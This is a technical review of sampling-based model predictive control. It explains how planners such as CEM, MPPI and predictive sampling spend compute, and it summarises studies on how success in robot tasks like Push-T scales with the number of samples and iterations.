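# Planning Compute and Control Performance in Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control, and the Evidence on Scaling Test-Time Search

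## How a sampling-based planner chooses an action, and how its compute is counted

In model predictive control (MPC), a controller uses a model of a real or simulated machine to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one or first few, measures the resulting state, and plans again. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) dates the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978, and lists chemical and nuclear process control, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots among MPC's uses.

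Sampling-based MPC generates many candidate action sequences at random, simulates each one in a model of the system, and acts on the best one or on an average of the good ones. It needs no derivatives of the model, so it suits tasks where a robot makes and breaks contact with objects and the physics changes abruptly. The simulations in a batch are independent, so a graphics processor can run thousands in parallel. The model can be a conventional physics engine or a neural network trained on data. In either case, an engineer can change the amount of search after the model is finished, without retraining anything.

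### The planning loop

The *state* describes the system at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. An *action* is a command the controller issues, such as a set of motor torques. After each action, the environment gives a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. The *return* is the total reward over an episode. For tasks that either succeed or fail, researchers report the *success rate* instead.

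Push-T, a common simulated benchmark, makes a convenient example. A pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a target position on a flat surface. A sampling-based controller handles it like this:

1. **Observe.** The controller receives the current camera image.
2. **Sample.** The planner draws a few hundred candidate action sequences at random. Each one specifies how the pusher would move over the next short stretch of time.
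3. **Roll out.** For each candidate, the model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. One such simulated run is a *rollout*.
4. **Score.** The planner gives each rollout a number for how well it went.
5. **Update.** The planner shifts its sampling distribution towards the candidates with the best scores. Many planners then go back to step 2 and sample again from the improved distribution. Each pass through steps 2 to 5 is one *refinement iteration*.
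6. **Act.** The controller carries out the first action of the final plan, or the first few.
7. **Replan.** The controller takes a new observation and starts over.

Engineers also call this scheme receding-horizon control because step 7 moves the planning horizon forward with the machine. Replanning also limits the damage from a faulty model. Each prediction after the first builds on an earlier one, so errors accumulate along a rollout, and a fresh observation clears them.

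The score in step 4 usually has two parts. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, write it in the form

$$\text{score} \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\,\hat r_t \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,\hat Q(z_H, a_H).$$

Here H is the planning horizon, the number of model steps in each rollout. The term r̂ₜ is the reward that the model predicts at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The last term is the *terminal value function*, a learned estimate of the return from the final predicted state z_H and action a_H onwards. Without it, the planner would ignore everything past step H. For instance, it would not step back from a wall to walk around it if the reward for doing so came after step H.

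The last term can make up most of the score. If γ = 0.99 (a common setting), the horizon is three steps, and the task gives the same reward at every step forever, the three simulated steps supply about 3% of the score and the value function supplies the other 97%. The ranking of candidates depends on differences between scores, so the simulated steps can matter more than that share suggests, but a short-horizon planner of this kind still depends heavily on its value estimate.

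Planners that use a physics engine usually minimise a hand-written cost instead of maximising reward, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed. When the goal is given as an image, the score can be the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, with no reward term.

### Physics simulators and learned models

The planning loop needs a model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Howell and colleagues use MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates a humanoid body with 27 degrees of freedom about 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread. They note that a planner can control only what its model can simulate much faster than real time, which rules out most fluids, cloth and soft bodies. A physics engine also needs the full state of the world, including the position of every object, which a robot with a camera does not have.

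A learned dynamics model, or *world model*, replaces the engine in step 3. Most current versions work in a *latent* space. An encoder network compresses the observation into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how an action changes that list. The planner needs only the compressed state and whatever the score requires, so it doesn't have to generate images of the future. Four such systems appear repeatedly in the literature on planning compute.

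*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced PlaNet, which learns a latent model and a reward predictor from camera images and then plans in the latent space. PlaNet has no policy network or value function, so it scores each candidate action sequence only by the sum of its predicted rewards. The team tested it on six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite.

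Hansen, Wang and Su's TD-MPC jointly trains a terminal value function and a latent model that captures only what helps to predict reward. It also trains a *policy*, a network that outputs an action without search, and adds a few candidates from the policy to the random ones.

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) revised that design so that one set of settings worked on 104 continuous-control tasks, and trained a single 317-million-parameter agent to perform 80 tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, and lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

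In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 15 million parameters on recorded images and actions, without rewards. At test time, the planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to the picture's encoding. Push-T is one of their four test tasks.

When a planner uses a learned model instead of an exact simulator, a poor result may come from weak search or from wrong predictions. Howell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a traditional simulator at hand to tell the two apart. Hafner and colleagues made that comparison by running PlaNet's planner on the true simulator. On the task of making a simulated cheetah run, the return was 662 with the learned model and 656 with the simulator, so the learned model caused no measurable loss. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, the returns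 were 700 and 825, so model error may have lowered the result.

### Three rules for updating the plan

*Do My Samples Help?* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the common planners as a single loop of sampling, rolling out, scoring, updating and selecting. The planners differ in how they use the scores.

**Keep the best.** The simplest rule draws N sequences from a fixed distribution, rolls them all out and acts on the winner. Researchers call this *random shooting*. Predictive sampling, the version in the paper of that name by Howell and colleagues, searches around the previous plan:

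1. Take the current plan.
2. Make N − 1 copies of it and add Gaussian noise to each. Keep the unaltered plan as the Nth candidate.
3. Roll out all N from the current state.
4. Make the best one the new plan.

Because the candidates always include the unaltered plan, a cycle never replaces it with one that scores worse in the model. Howell and colleagues also shrink the search by describing the plan with three points per actuator on a smooth curve. For their humanoid, which has 21 actuators and a 23-step plan, this reduces the numbers to be chosen from 483 to 63. They present the method as a baseline and were surprised by how well it performed against planners that use derivatives.

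**Refit to the elite.** The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) changes the width of its search as well as its centre:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution for every action in the plan, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw N action sequences from it.
3. Roll out and score each one.
4. Select the best-scoring few, the *elites*.
5. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to the mean and spread of the elites.
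6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for I iterations, then act on the final mean.

If the elites have similar first actions, the spread for that action narrows and the next batch of samples explores finer variations; otherwise the search stays wide. PlaNet keeps the best 100 of 1,000 candidates as elites in each round, and LeWorldModel keeps 30 of 300. Maes and colleagues caution that CEM can settle on a plan that is only locally good, and that it becomes harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

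**Average by score.** *Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) gives better candidates more influence instead of counting a chosen group equally. TD-MPC uses a variant that combines this weighting with elites:

1. Draw N sequences from the current distribution and add a few from the learned policy.
2. Roll out and score each one, and keep the top 64.
3. Give each survivor a weight of exp(τ × score), where τ is a temperature setting.
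4. Set the mean and spread of the distribution to the weighted mean and weighted spread of the survivors.
5. Repeat for I iterations, then sample an action from the final distribution.

With TD-MPC2's setting of τ = 0.5, a candidate that scores 2 points above another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 10 points above gets about 150 times its weight. If τ is high enough, the top candidate gets all the weight, which is why Howell and colleagues describe predictive sampling as a special case of MPPI. They also describe it as CEM with a distribution that does not adapt. TD-MPC also keeps the spread above a minimum, because the team found that it otherwise collapsed at very different speeds on different tasks and sometimes left the planner stuck.

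All of these planners can carry work over from one decision to the next, which is called *warm starting*. A five-step plan from the previous decision still covers four of the five steps the planner must now consider, so TD-MPC shifts its previous mean forward by one step and starts from there, with a wide spread so that the search can still escape a bad plan. Howell and colleagues argue that warm starting spreads the optimisation over many planning cycles, which lets predictive sampling use a single iteration per cycle. PlaNet instead resets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 after every observation, to avoid local optima. Counting compute per plan therefore leaves out some of the search behind a warm-started planner's action, since earlier plans contributed to it.

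### Counting model calls

Three settings determine the cost of a plan. N is the number of candidate sequences in one refinement iteration, I is the number of iterations, and H is the number of model steps in each rollout. A planner performs N × I rollouts, and each rollout calls the model H times, so

$$\text{model calls per plan} \;=\; N \times I \times H.$$

Notation varies between papers. Hafner and colleagues write J for the number of samples and K for the number of elites, whereas Dierking and colleagues write S for the number of samples and K for the number of iterations.

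Planning time depends on how many model calls can run in parallel as well as on the total. The N candidates in an iteration are independent, so a graphics processor can advance all of them by one step in one batch. Steps within a rollout must run in order because the model needs each predicted state to compute the next. Iterations must also run in order because the scores from one determine the distribution that the next samples from. Hence I × H calls must run one after another however much hardware is available. Doubling either N or H doubles the total, but only doubling H increases the number of sequential calls. On a single graphics processor, Dierking and colleagues found that planning time grew roughly in proportion to the number of simulated steps and less than proportionally with the number of parallel rollouts.

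On Push-T, LeWorldModel plans with 300 samples per iteration, 30 iterations and a horizon of 5. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) calculate in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* that each plan therefore takes 300 × 30 = 9,000 rollouts and 9,000 × 5 = 45,000 model calls. The longest chain of calls that must run one after another is 30 × 5 = 150. On the other three tasks, Maes and colleagues cap the iterations at 10, which reduces the total to 15,000 model calls and the chain to 50.

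TD-MPC draws 512 samples, runs 6 iterations and looks 5 steps ahead, so each plan takes 512 × 6 × 5 = 15,360 model calls. The policy suggests 5% more candidates, which brings the total to roughly 16,100. The longest chain of sequential calls is 6 × 5 = 30. Hansen, Wang and Su used 8 iterations for a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions and 12 for the simulated humanoid, which takes about 30,700 calls per plan before counting the policy samples.

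| Planner | Model | N | I | H | Calls per plan | Calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | learned | 1,000 | 10 | 12 | 120,000 | 120 |
| TD-MPC | learned | 512 | 6 | 5 | 15,360 | 30 |
| TD-MPC2 | learned | 512 | 6 | 3 | 9,216 | 18 |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | learned | 300 | 30 | 5 | 45,000 | 150 |
| LeWorldModel, other tasks | learned | 300 | 10 | 5 | 15,000 | 50 |
| Predictive sampling, humanoid | physics engine | 10 | 1 | 23 | 230 | 23 |

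These counts allow clean comparisons within one system, where only the settings change. Across systems they need care, for two reasons.

The compute required for each model call varies between planners. LeWorldModel's predictor is a transformer with about 10 million parameters, while the dynamics network in the standard TD-MPC2 agent has about 840,000. The formula also leaves out the networks that predict reward and terminal value, and TD-MPC2's value functions contain well over half its parameters.

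Plans also differ in how many actions they supply. One LeWorldModel step covers a block of five environment actions, and the controller carries out the entire plan before it searches again, so a 45,000-call plan supplies 25 actions at 1,800 calls each. TD-MPC searches again for every decision and uses 15,360 calls each time. Over an episode, LeWorldModel's evaluations allow 50 actions, which takes two plans and 90,000 calls on Push-T. TD-MPC2 makes about 500 decisions in a Control Suite episode, which takes some 4.6 million calls, even though each of its plans uses a fifth as many calls as LeWorldModel's.

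Hansen, Wang and Su open their paper by listing "better performance as computational budget for planning increases" as an advantage of MPC with a learned model. Hafner and colleagues likewise saw promise in improving an agent just by giving it more search, and cited results in Go. Neither statement specifies which of the three settings to raise, or how far performance improves before extra samples bring diminishing returns. The first question is therefore how return changes with N, I and H separately. The second is whether a smaller or less thoroughly trained model with a long search can match a better model with a short one, and if so, how much planning compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute.

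## The number of sampled action sequences

Raising N often adds less planning time than raising either of the other two settings, because a graphics processor can roll out extra candidates in the same batch. In experiments, return or success tends to climb steeply over the first few dozen samples and then level off, often well short of the 300 that LeWorldModel uses. This is largely because the best of N random draws improves very slowly once N is large, and good candidates become exponentially rarer as plans get longer or the machine gains more joints.

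### The best of N draws

Suppose that a planner uses random shooting, so that it acts on the best of N independent draws, and that the scores of the candidates roughly follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one candidate lands more than t standard deviations above the mean is then about exp(−t²/2), ignoring a factor that changes slowly. Among N candidates, the expected number above that level is N·exp(−t²/2). The winner sits near the level where this number falls to 1, which gives t = √(2 ln N) and

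$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \;\approx\; \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

At practical values of N, the formula slightly overestimates the best candidate's expected lead over the average one. The exact lead is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The first ten candidates add more than twice as much to the lead as the last 9,000. By the formula, N must be raised to its fourth power to double the lead.

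Real scores also can't exceed that of the best possible plan, so actual curves flatten sooner than the formula implies. After a good warm start or several refinement iterations, the candidates resemble one another, so the spread σ is small and extra samples add little. The gain is also in the score the model predicts, and it may not carry over to the real environment.

The argument also covers predictive sampling. It applies less directly to CEM when the planner keeps a fixed share of candidates as elites, because the top quarter of a normal distribution averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean whether N is 16 or 256. Extra samples instead make the refit more precise. With 4 elites, the estimated spread of each action is typically off by about 40%; with 64 elites, by about 9%. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of elites, so each additional sample helps less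 here too.

### Coverage, and a chain that random search cannot climb

The bell-curve argument assumes that random candidates include some reasonable ones. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) constructed a small environment where random candidates usually include no reasonable ones, even though the planner has a perfect model and value function.

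The environment is a chain of states. At each state the agent has A possible actions. One of them moves it a step along the chain, and all the others drop it into a dead end that it can never leave. The only reward lies at the far end. A state on the chain has some value, because the agent could still reach the reward, whereas the dead end has none. The planner samples m action sequences of n steps uniformly at random (N and H in the notation used so far) and succeeds if at least one of them has a value above zero. The probability follows in three steps:

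1. A random sequence stays on the chain only if all n of its actions are the right one, which has probability 1/Aⁿ.
2. It therefore fails with probability 1 − 1/Aⁿ, and all m independent sequences fail with probability (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ.
3. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^{n}}\right)^{m}.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, a three-step search has 1,000 possible sequences and finds a valuable one with probability 0.63. A ten-step search has 10 billion, and the probability falls to about 10⁻⁷. Each additional step multiplies the samples needed by ten. A one-step planner would almost certainly sample the right action, and the perfect value function would identify it. Chang and colleagues note that the agent could avoid the failure by acting on the value function without any search.

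The chain is close to a worst case because only a perfect sequence scores above zero. A sequence with nine right actions out of ten scores the same as one with none, so refinement has no better candidate to build on until one is perfect. Most control tasks have graded scores. A humanoid that leans slightly less gets a slightly better score, and the next round of samples can build on it. Howell and colleagues' humanoid plan has 63 free numbers. If a usable plan needed all 63 to fall in the better half of their range, a random draw would succeed about once in 10¹⁹ attempts, yet predictive sampling controls that humanoid with 10 candidates per plan. Warm starts, refinement and graded scores let a planner find a good plan piece by piece, to an extent that depends on the task.

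### How many samples count: effective sample size

MPPI averages candidates, so it matters how many of them carry real weight in the average. The usual measure is the *effective sample size* (ESS). If candidate k has weight wₖ,

$$\text{ESS} \;=\; \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

*ProxPI* (2026), a paper on combining MPPI with learned priors, interprets the effective sample size (ESS) as the number of rollouts that contribute as if all had equal weight. It equals N when the weights are equal and 1 when a single rollout has all the weight. For example, if a planner with TD-MPC2's temperature setting keeps 64 candidates and one scores 10 points above the other 63, which tie, that candidate gets about 148 times the weight of each of the others. The ESS is then 211² / (148² + 63), or about 2, even though the planner simulated at least 64 rollouts.

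The expected ESS is N / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the distribution the planner samples from and the ideal one, which puts probability on plans with good scores. If the numbers in a plan contribute independently, 1 + χ² is a product with one factor per number. A mild mismatch, with a factor of 1.2 per number, divides the sample count by about 95 for a plan of 25 numbers and by about 9,100 for a plan of 50. The loss therefore grows exponentially with plan length, as in the N-chain, but less severely.

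A planner can raise its ESS by weighting candidates more evenly. *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference* (2015) explains that at a low temperature one trajectory dominates and the ESS drops towards one. (TD-MPC's τ has the opposite effect because it multiplies the scores, whereas most papers divide them by a temperature.) More even weighting also gives poorer plans more influence on the average. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) therefore bases its finite-sample analysis on the variance of the reweighted distribution and the expected normalised weight, from which the effective sample size follows.

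A controller can still work when its ESS is low. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, ran MPPI with 500 samples on a linear system for 200 steps. The ESS averaged about 1.5 rollouts, or 0.3% of the samples, while their stability guarantee required 153. The system settled anyway, and they describe such low values as normal for MPPI and the guarantee as sufficient but not necessary. They suggest watching for sudden drops in ESS, which coincided with high-cost regions or with samples pointing in unhelpful directions. When the ESS is near one, MPPI in effect picks the best of N samples, so the benefit of adding samples should grow about as slowly as √(2 ln N).

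### A measured curve on four tasks

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, measured the effect of N in a current learned model. They trained LeWorldModel on four tasks: Push-T; Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block; TwoRooms, a navigation task; and Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. They froze each model and varied N from 1 to 256 in powers of two, keeping 30 refinement iterations and a horizon of five model steps. As in the original LeWorldModel evaluations, each episode uses two plans of 25 actions. The goal is the image recorded 25 steps after the starting point in the same stretch of data. CEM keeps a quarter of the candidates as elites, and the candidates always include the current mean.

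Each figure below is the percentage of episodes that succeeded with plain CEM on the unmodified LeWorldModel, averaged over three random seeds of 50 episodes each.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0 | 35 | 37 | 56 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 89 | 87 |
| Reacher | 2 | 44 | 41 | 65 | 72 | 75 | 83 | 83 | 85 |
| TwoRooms | 13 | 55 | 57 | 57 | 68 | 79 | 79 | 77 | 78 |
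| Cube | 45 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 57 | 63 | 64 | 63 | 64 |

With one sample there is no search, and the controller carries out the starting plan, which is all zeros in standardised action units. On Push-T that never works. Success reaches 74% at 16 samples (with a standard deviation of 7.2 points across the seeds), 83% at 32 (4.2), 89% at 128 (6.1) and 87% at 256 (4.2). Going from 32 samples to 256 increases the model calls per plan from 4,800 to 38,400 and gains four points, which is six episodes out of 150 and within the noise. The standard deviations in the table mostly lie between 3 and 11 points. They reflect different evaluation episodes on one trained model per task, so retraining the model would add further variation.

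Reacher and TwoRooms follow the same pattern, with most of the gain achieved by 32 to 64 samples. Search helps less on Cube, where almost half the episodes succeed with the all-zero plan, presumably because little movement is needed. Search adds only about 19 points there before success levels off at 64%.

The curves also have a step between 4 and 8 samples on Push-T and Reacher, probably because of the elite rule. The planner keeps a quarter of the candidates as elites, which rounds to one elite at 2 or 4 samples. CEM cannot estimate a spread from one elite, so the planner leaves the search width unchanged and moves to the best candidate each time. At 8 samples it has two elites and can begin to narrow the search.

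MPPI's curves are less regular. On Push-T it levels off at about 60% from 8 samples, well below CEM. On TwoRooms it reaches 95% at 256 samples, well above CEM. On Reacher it stays between 37% and 49% from 2 to 64 samples, then climbs to 65% at 128 and 73% at 256, with no sign of flattening. Fu and Ning's MPPI keeps its search width fixed and uses one temperature per task at every sample count, whereas CEM narrows its search as it goes, which may explain some of the difference. The point where the curve flattens therefore depends on both the planner and the task, and a default of 300 samples can be far too many for one combination and too few for another.

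On easy tasks, adding samples can make little difference to performance even when the sample count is low. Spisak (2023), in *Stochastic Optimization for Autonomous Navigation, Leveraging Parallel Computation*, steered a simulated ground vehicle around obstacles with MPPI and CEM, using up to 3,000 samples. Averaged over the courses, the distance travelled to the goal varied only slightly with the sample count. On a course with four obstacles, MPPI's route varied with the random seed at 100 samples and still did at 3,000, where only two of the four seeds Spisak compared gave the same route.

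### Sampling closer to good plans

A planner wastes few samples if its sampling distribution is already close to the optimal one. *Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) shows that, for the class of problems from which MPPI derives, finding the optimal control is equivalent to finding the optimal sampling distribution, and a near-optimal proposal gives near-optimal sampling efficiency. In practice, planners get closer to the optimal distribution by using a learned policy or by adapting their distribution as they go.

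In the N-chain, sampling from a policy can make finding a good sequence much more likely. If the policy picks the right action half the time instead of one time in ten, a ten-step sequence stays on the chain with probability 1/1,024. A set of 1,000 such sequences then contains at least one that stays on the chain with probability 0.62, compared with 10⁻⁷ for uniform sampling. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 mix policy samples with random ones for this reason. Chang and colleagues caution that the combinatorial problem returns as the horizon grows, particularly when the policy is imperfect.

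Fu and Ning tested a policy-based start called prior-guided CEM (PG-CEM). They trained a small network on top of each frozen model to imitate the recorded behaviour. The network takes the encodings of the current and goal images and outputs a complete 25-action plan. PG-CEM uses that plan as the starting mean instead of zeros and then searches as usual. With one sample, the controller just carries out the network's plan.

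| Task | Imitated plan alone (N = 1) | PG-CEM, N = 16 | PG-CEM, N = 256 | Plain CEM, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85 | 89 | 92 | 87 |
| Reacher | 79 | 85 | 87 | 85 |
| Cube | 100 | 95 | 89 | 64 |
| TwoRooms | 100 | 96 | 95 | 78 |

On Push-T, the imitated plan alone does about as well as a 256-sample search started from zeros, and searching from the imitated plan adds about seven points. On Cube and TwoRooms, the imitated plan gets a perfect score, and searching from it lowers the score. MPPI lowers scores more. When it starts from the imitated plan on Push-T, its score falls from 85% with one sample to 62% with 256. The setting favours imitation because the network was trained on goals 25 steps ahead in the recorded data, and the test goals are of the same kind. Still, the Cube result shows that the task allows scores above 64%, where plain CEM plateaus.

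Other methods reshape the sampling distribution during the search. *Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral Strategies* (Asmar, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) lets MPPI adapt its distribution within each control step, much as CEM does. In simulations that included several cars on a track, this adaptive version beat standard MPPI with fewer samples, and its advantage grew with the number of action dimensions, as expected from the coverage argument. *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation* (Schramm, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues, 2026) fits a quadratic approximation to the cost around the current plan. Combining this approximation with MPPI's Gaussian gives another Gaussian, shifted and stretched along the valley where the cost is low. The planner samples from the new Gaussian and weights candidates only by the part of the cost that the approximation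 misses. On benchmark functions, a cart-pole and a manipulation task with contact, it converged faster than plain MPPI and did better with few samples. Where the cost has no usable derivatives, however, the method must estimate slope and curvature from additional cost evaluations, which a fair budget should include.

### Better noise and reused candidates

Standard CEM samples each action in a plan independently, so the noise largely cancels. If an action sets a velocity, 30 independent random actions move the machine about √30, or 5.5, times as far as one does, while 30 identical actions move it 30 times as far. Most candidates therefore jitter near the starting point and give the planner little information about anything further away.

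Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, addressed this with iCEM, a version of CEM whose noise is correlated in time. The strength of each frequency f in an action sequence is proportional to 1/f^β, so β = 0 gives ordinary independent noise and larger values give slower, smoother movements. The team found that successful action sequences for a humanoid getting up from the floor followed this pattern with β of roughly 1.5, whichever of two noise settings had produced them.

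iCEM also stops throwing work away. By Pinneri and colleagues' count, a standard CEM planner discards about 55,000 sampled actions at every control step. Theirs carries 30% of the elites into the next iteration, and it carries the same share into the next control step after shifting them forward in time. It does not carry over all of them, because old elites would dominate the new samples and collapse the search width. It draws fewer candidates in later iterations, when the search has narrowed, and it executes the first action of the best sequence it has seen. Standard CEM executes the final mean, which it has never actually scored.

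The team tested iCEM on simulated locomotion and manipulation tasks with up to 30 action dimensions and a horizon of 30, using the exact simulator as the model so that prediction errors could not affect the comparison. iCEM needed 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples than earlier CEM variants and raised performance by factors of 1.2 to 10. On Relocate, where a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must pick up a ball and carry it to a target, it reached 90% success with 13.7 times fewer samples. The team also reported a speed-up with learned PlaNet models, without a substantial loss of performance. Researchers still use the method, and *Bilinear World Models* (2026) evaluates a variant with β = 2 that passes the best five sequences from each iteration to the next.

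Random draws also leave gaps and clusters. In *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck replace them with sets of points computed in advance to cover a Gaussian evenly. They then shift and stretch each set to match the planner's current distribution. Reusing the same points in every iteration made the search settle too early, so their variants either rotate the set at random or compute a separate set for each iteration. They compared these variants with iCEM on two classic problems, a weak car that must rock its way up a hill and a cart that must swing a pole upright. They used 20 to 300 samples, three iterations and 100 runs per setting.

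The deterministic points gave lower costs on both problems, especially at small sample counts. On the hill problem, the methods' costs converged as the count rose, but none matched iCEM with 10,000 samples, so they levelled off some way above the best cost that search could reach. A variant that estimated correlations between every pair of actions in the plan did worse than the others on the cart-pole, probably because a small elite set cannot support so many estimates. Both tasks have a single control input, and the benefit for a robot with dozens of joints has yet to be shown.

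### Changing what the planner searches

Everything so far leaves the model alone and improves the sampling. Fu and Ning went the other way and trained the model so that its latent space is easier to search. Their control-geometry straightening (CGS) adds one term to LeWorldModel's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGS}} \;=\; \text{average over } t \neq s \text{ of } (q_{ts} - p_{ts})^2,$$

where t and s are different steps in the same short window of recorded data. Here pₜₛ is the cosine of the angle between the two actions aₜ and aₛ, and qₜₛ is the cosine of the angle between the changes in the latent state that follow them. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Two similar actions should therefore move the latent state in similar directions, and opposite actions in opposite directions.

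Their analysis of a linear model explains why this should help a planner. If the latent state evolves as zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Baₜ, the loss reaches zero only when A is the identity matrix and B treats all action directions equally. The final latent state is then the starting state plus B times the sum of the actions, so the planner only has to search over that sum. This reduces the search from one dimension per action component per step to one per action component, and the cost function rises equally steeply in each. The analysis also gives an error bound for MPPI whose sampling term shrinks as 1/√N. LeWorldModel's real predictor is a transformer, so the linear result motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

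On Push-T, CGS lets plain CEM reach 83% success with 16 samples, where the unmodified model needs 32. The gap is small at 256 samples, with 91% for CGS and 87% for the unmodified model. On Cube and TwoRooms, CGS also raises the plateau. At 256 samples, success rises from 64% to 82% on Cube and from 78% to 96% on TwoRooms. The unmodified model did not reach those higher scores at any sample count in the sweep, so part of the apparent saturation in N came from the latent space. Temporal straightening, an earlier loss that encourages the latent state to move in straight lines, did about as well on TwoRooms but brought no clear gain for CEM on Push-T.

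CGS did not help CEM on Reacher, where the two models scored 87% and 85% at 256 samples. Fu and Ning attribute this to the task's physics, because the movement of Reacher's fingertip depends on how the arm is already bent. A network given only the action explained none of the variance in that movement, while one also given the arm's state explained 98%. A loss that ties latent changes to actions alone can therefore help little on this task. The loss also needed a different weight for Push-T (0.01) than for the other tasks (0.5).

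A hierarchy changes the search space more drastically. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, which plans at two levels. The upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample. Each sample is a state that the system could reach within a fixed number of steps. The planner uses CEM to choose the noise, which determines a sequence of five subgoals leading to the goal. It then uses CEM again, with an ordinary learned model, to find the actions that reach each subgoal. Splitting a 25-step search into short ones avoids much of the exponential growth of the N-chain.

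The team varied the number of CEM samples at each level, keeping 10% as elites, and found that success rose with the number of samples. Penalizing extreme noise values, which otherwise lead the diffusion model to produce unrealistic states, raised success further. Their default is 300 samples per level.

They also tested whether more search would let a single-level model match ID-WM. On Push-T with random goals, which can take hundreds of steps, the single-level planner succeeded in 21% of episodes when it could replan 15 times. With 45 replans, which took about as much computing time as ID-WM, it succeeded in 28%, compared with 77% for ID-WM. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the single-level planner is limited by prediction errors over long rollouts, not by too little search. If each batch of 15 replans had an independent 21% chance of success, three batches would have succeeded about half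 the time, so most of the failures clearly could not be solved with a budget near this size. The cause could be model error, or successful 25-step plans could be so rare that tripling the search makes little difference. Running the same planner on the true simulator would distinguish between these explanations.

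## The number of refinement iterations

A planner that draws all its candidates in one batch searches only near its starting plan. Once the batch is large, adding samples improves the best candidate very slowly, whereas another iteration moves the centre of the search. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction and the planner averages the best 100 of 1,000 candidates. That average lies about 1.75 standard deviations from the starting plan in the rising direction, and averaging reduces the noise in every other direction to about 0.1 standard deviations. The next batch is centred on this average. If the score kept rising at the same rate and the search kept its width, ten batches of 1,000 would move the plan more than 17 standard deviations.

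Fiedler and Borghi's *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* gives an equation for this movement in MPPI. MPPI uses its samples to estimate the slope of a blurred version of the cost, in which each plan's cost depends on the costs of the plans around it. With unlimited samples, one iteration equals one step of gradient descent on this blurred cost. The step length is σ²/τ, where σ is the standard deviation of the sampling noise and τ is the temperature. Here τ divides the cost, unlike in TD-MPC.

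### An error bound for MPPI

Fu and Ning derived a bound that separates the contribution of iterations from that of samples. It assumes the linear latent model from their analysis of control-geometry straightening, and a cost equal to half the squared distance between the final latent state and the goal. Let Δᵢ be the cost of the planner's mean plan after i iterations minus the cost of the best plan. After I iterations,

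$$\sqrt{\Delta_I} \;\le\; q^{I}\sqrt{\Delta_0} \;+\; \frac{1-q^{I}}{1-q}\,b .$$

The factor q, between 0 and 1, is the share of the error that survives one iteration with unlimited samples:

$$q \;=\; \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\lambda/\tau}.$$

Here λ is the curvature of the cost in the flattest direction that affects it. The flattest direction sets the pace because the slope there gives the planner the least guidance. The term b is the error that a finite batch adds in each iteration:

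$$b \;=\; \sigma\,\mathcal{A}\,\sqrt{\frac{cH(1+\xi)\,r\,\ln(4rI/\zeta)}{2N}} .$$

The symbols in b are:

- N, I and H, the numbers of samples, iterations and model steps, as before.
- r, the number of components in one action.
- c, a scale factor for how far an action moves the latent state.
- ξ, the departure of the latent space from the ideal, in which the cost curves equally in every direction that affects it. It is 0 in the ideal case and must stay below 1.
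- ζ, the allowed probability of failure.
- 𝒜, a factor for the unevenness of MPPI's weights. It grows exponentially with r and with the square of the starting plan's distance from the best one.

The first formula comes from applying the bound √Δᵢ₊₁ ≤ q√Δᵢ + b repeatedly. Each iteration multiplies the old error by q and adds a batch error of at most b. After I iterations, the starting error has been multiplied by q^I, and the batch errors add up to at most b(1 + q + … + q^(I−1)), which equals the second term. More iterations therefore shrink the initial error toward zero but leave a floor of b/(1 − q). More samples lower the floor, because b falls as 1/√N.

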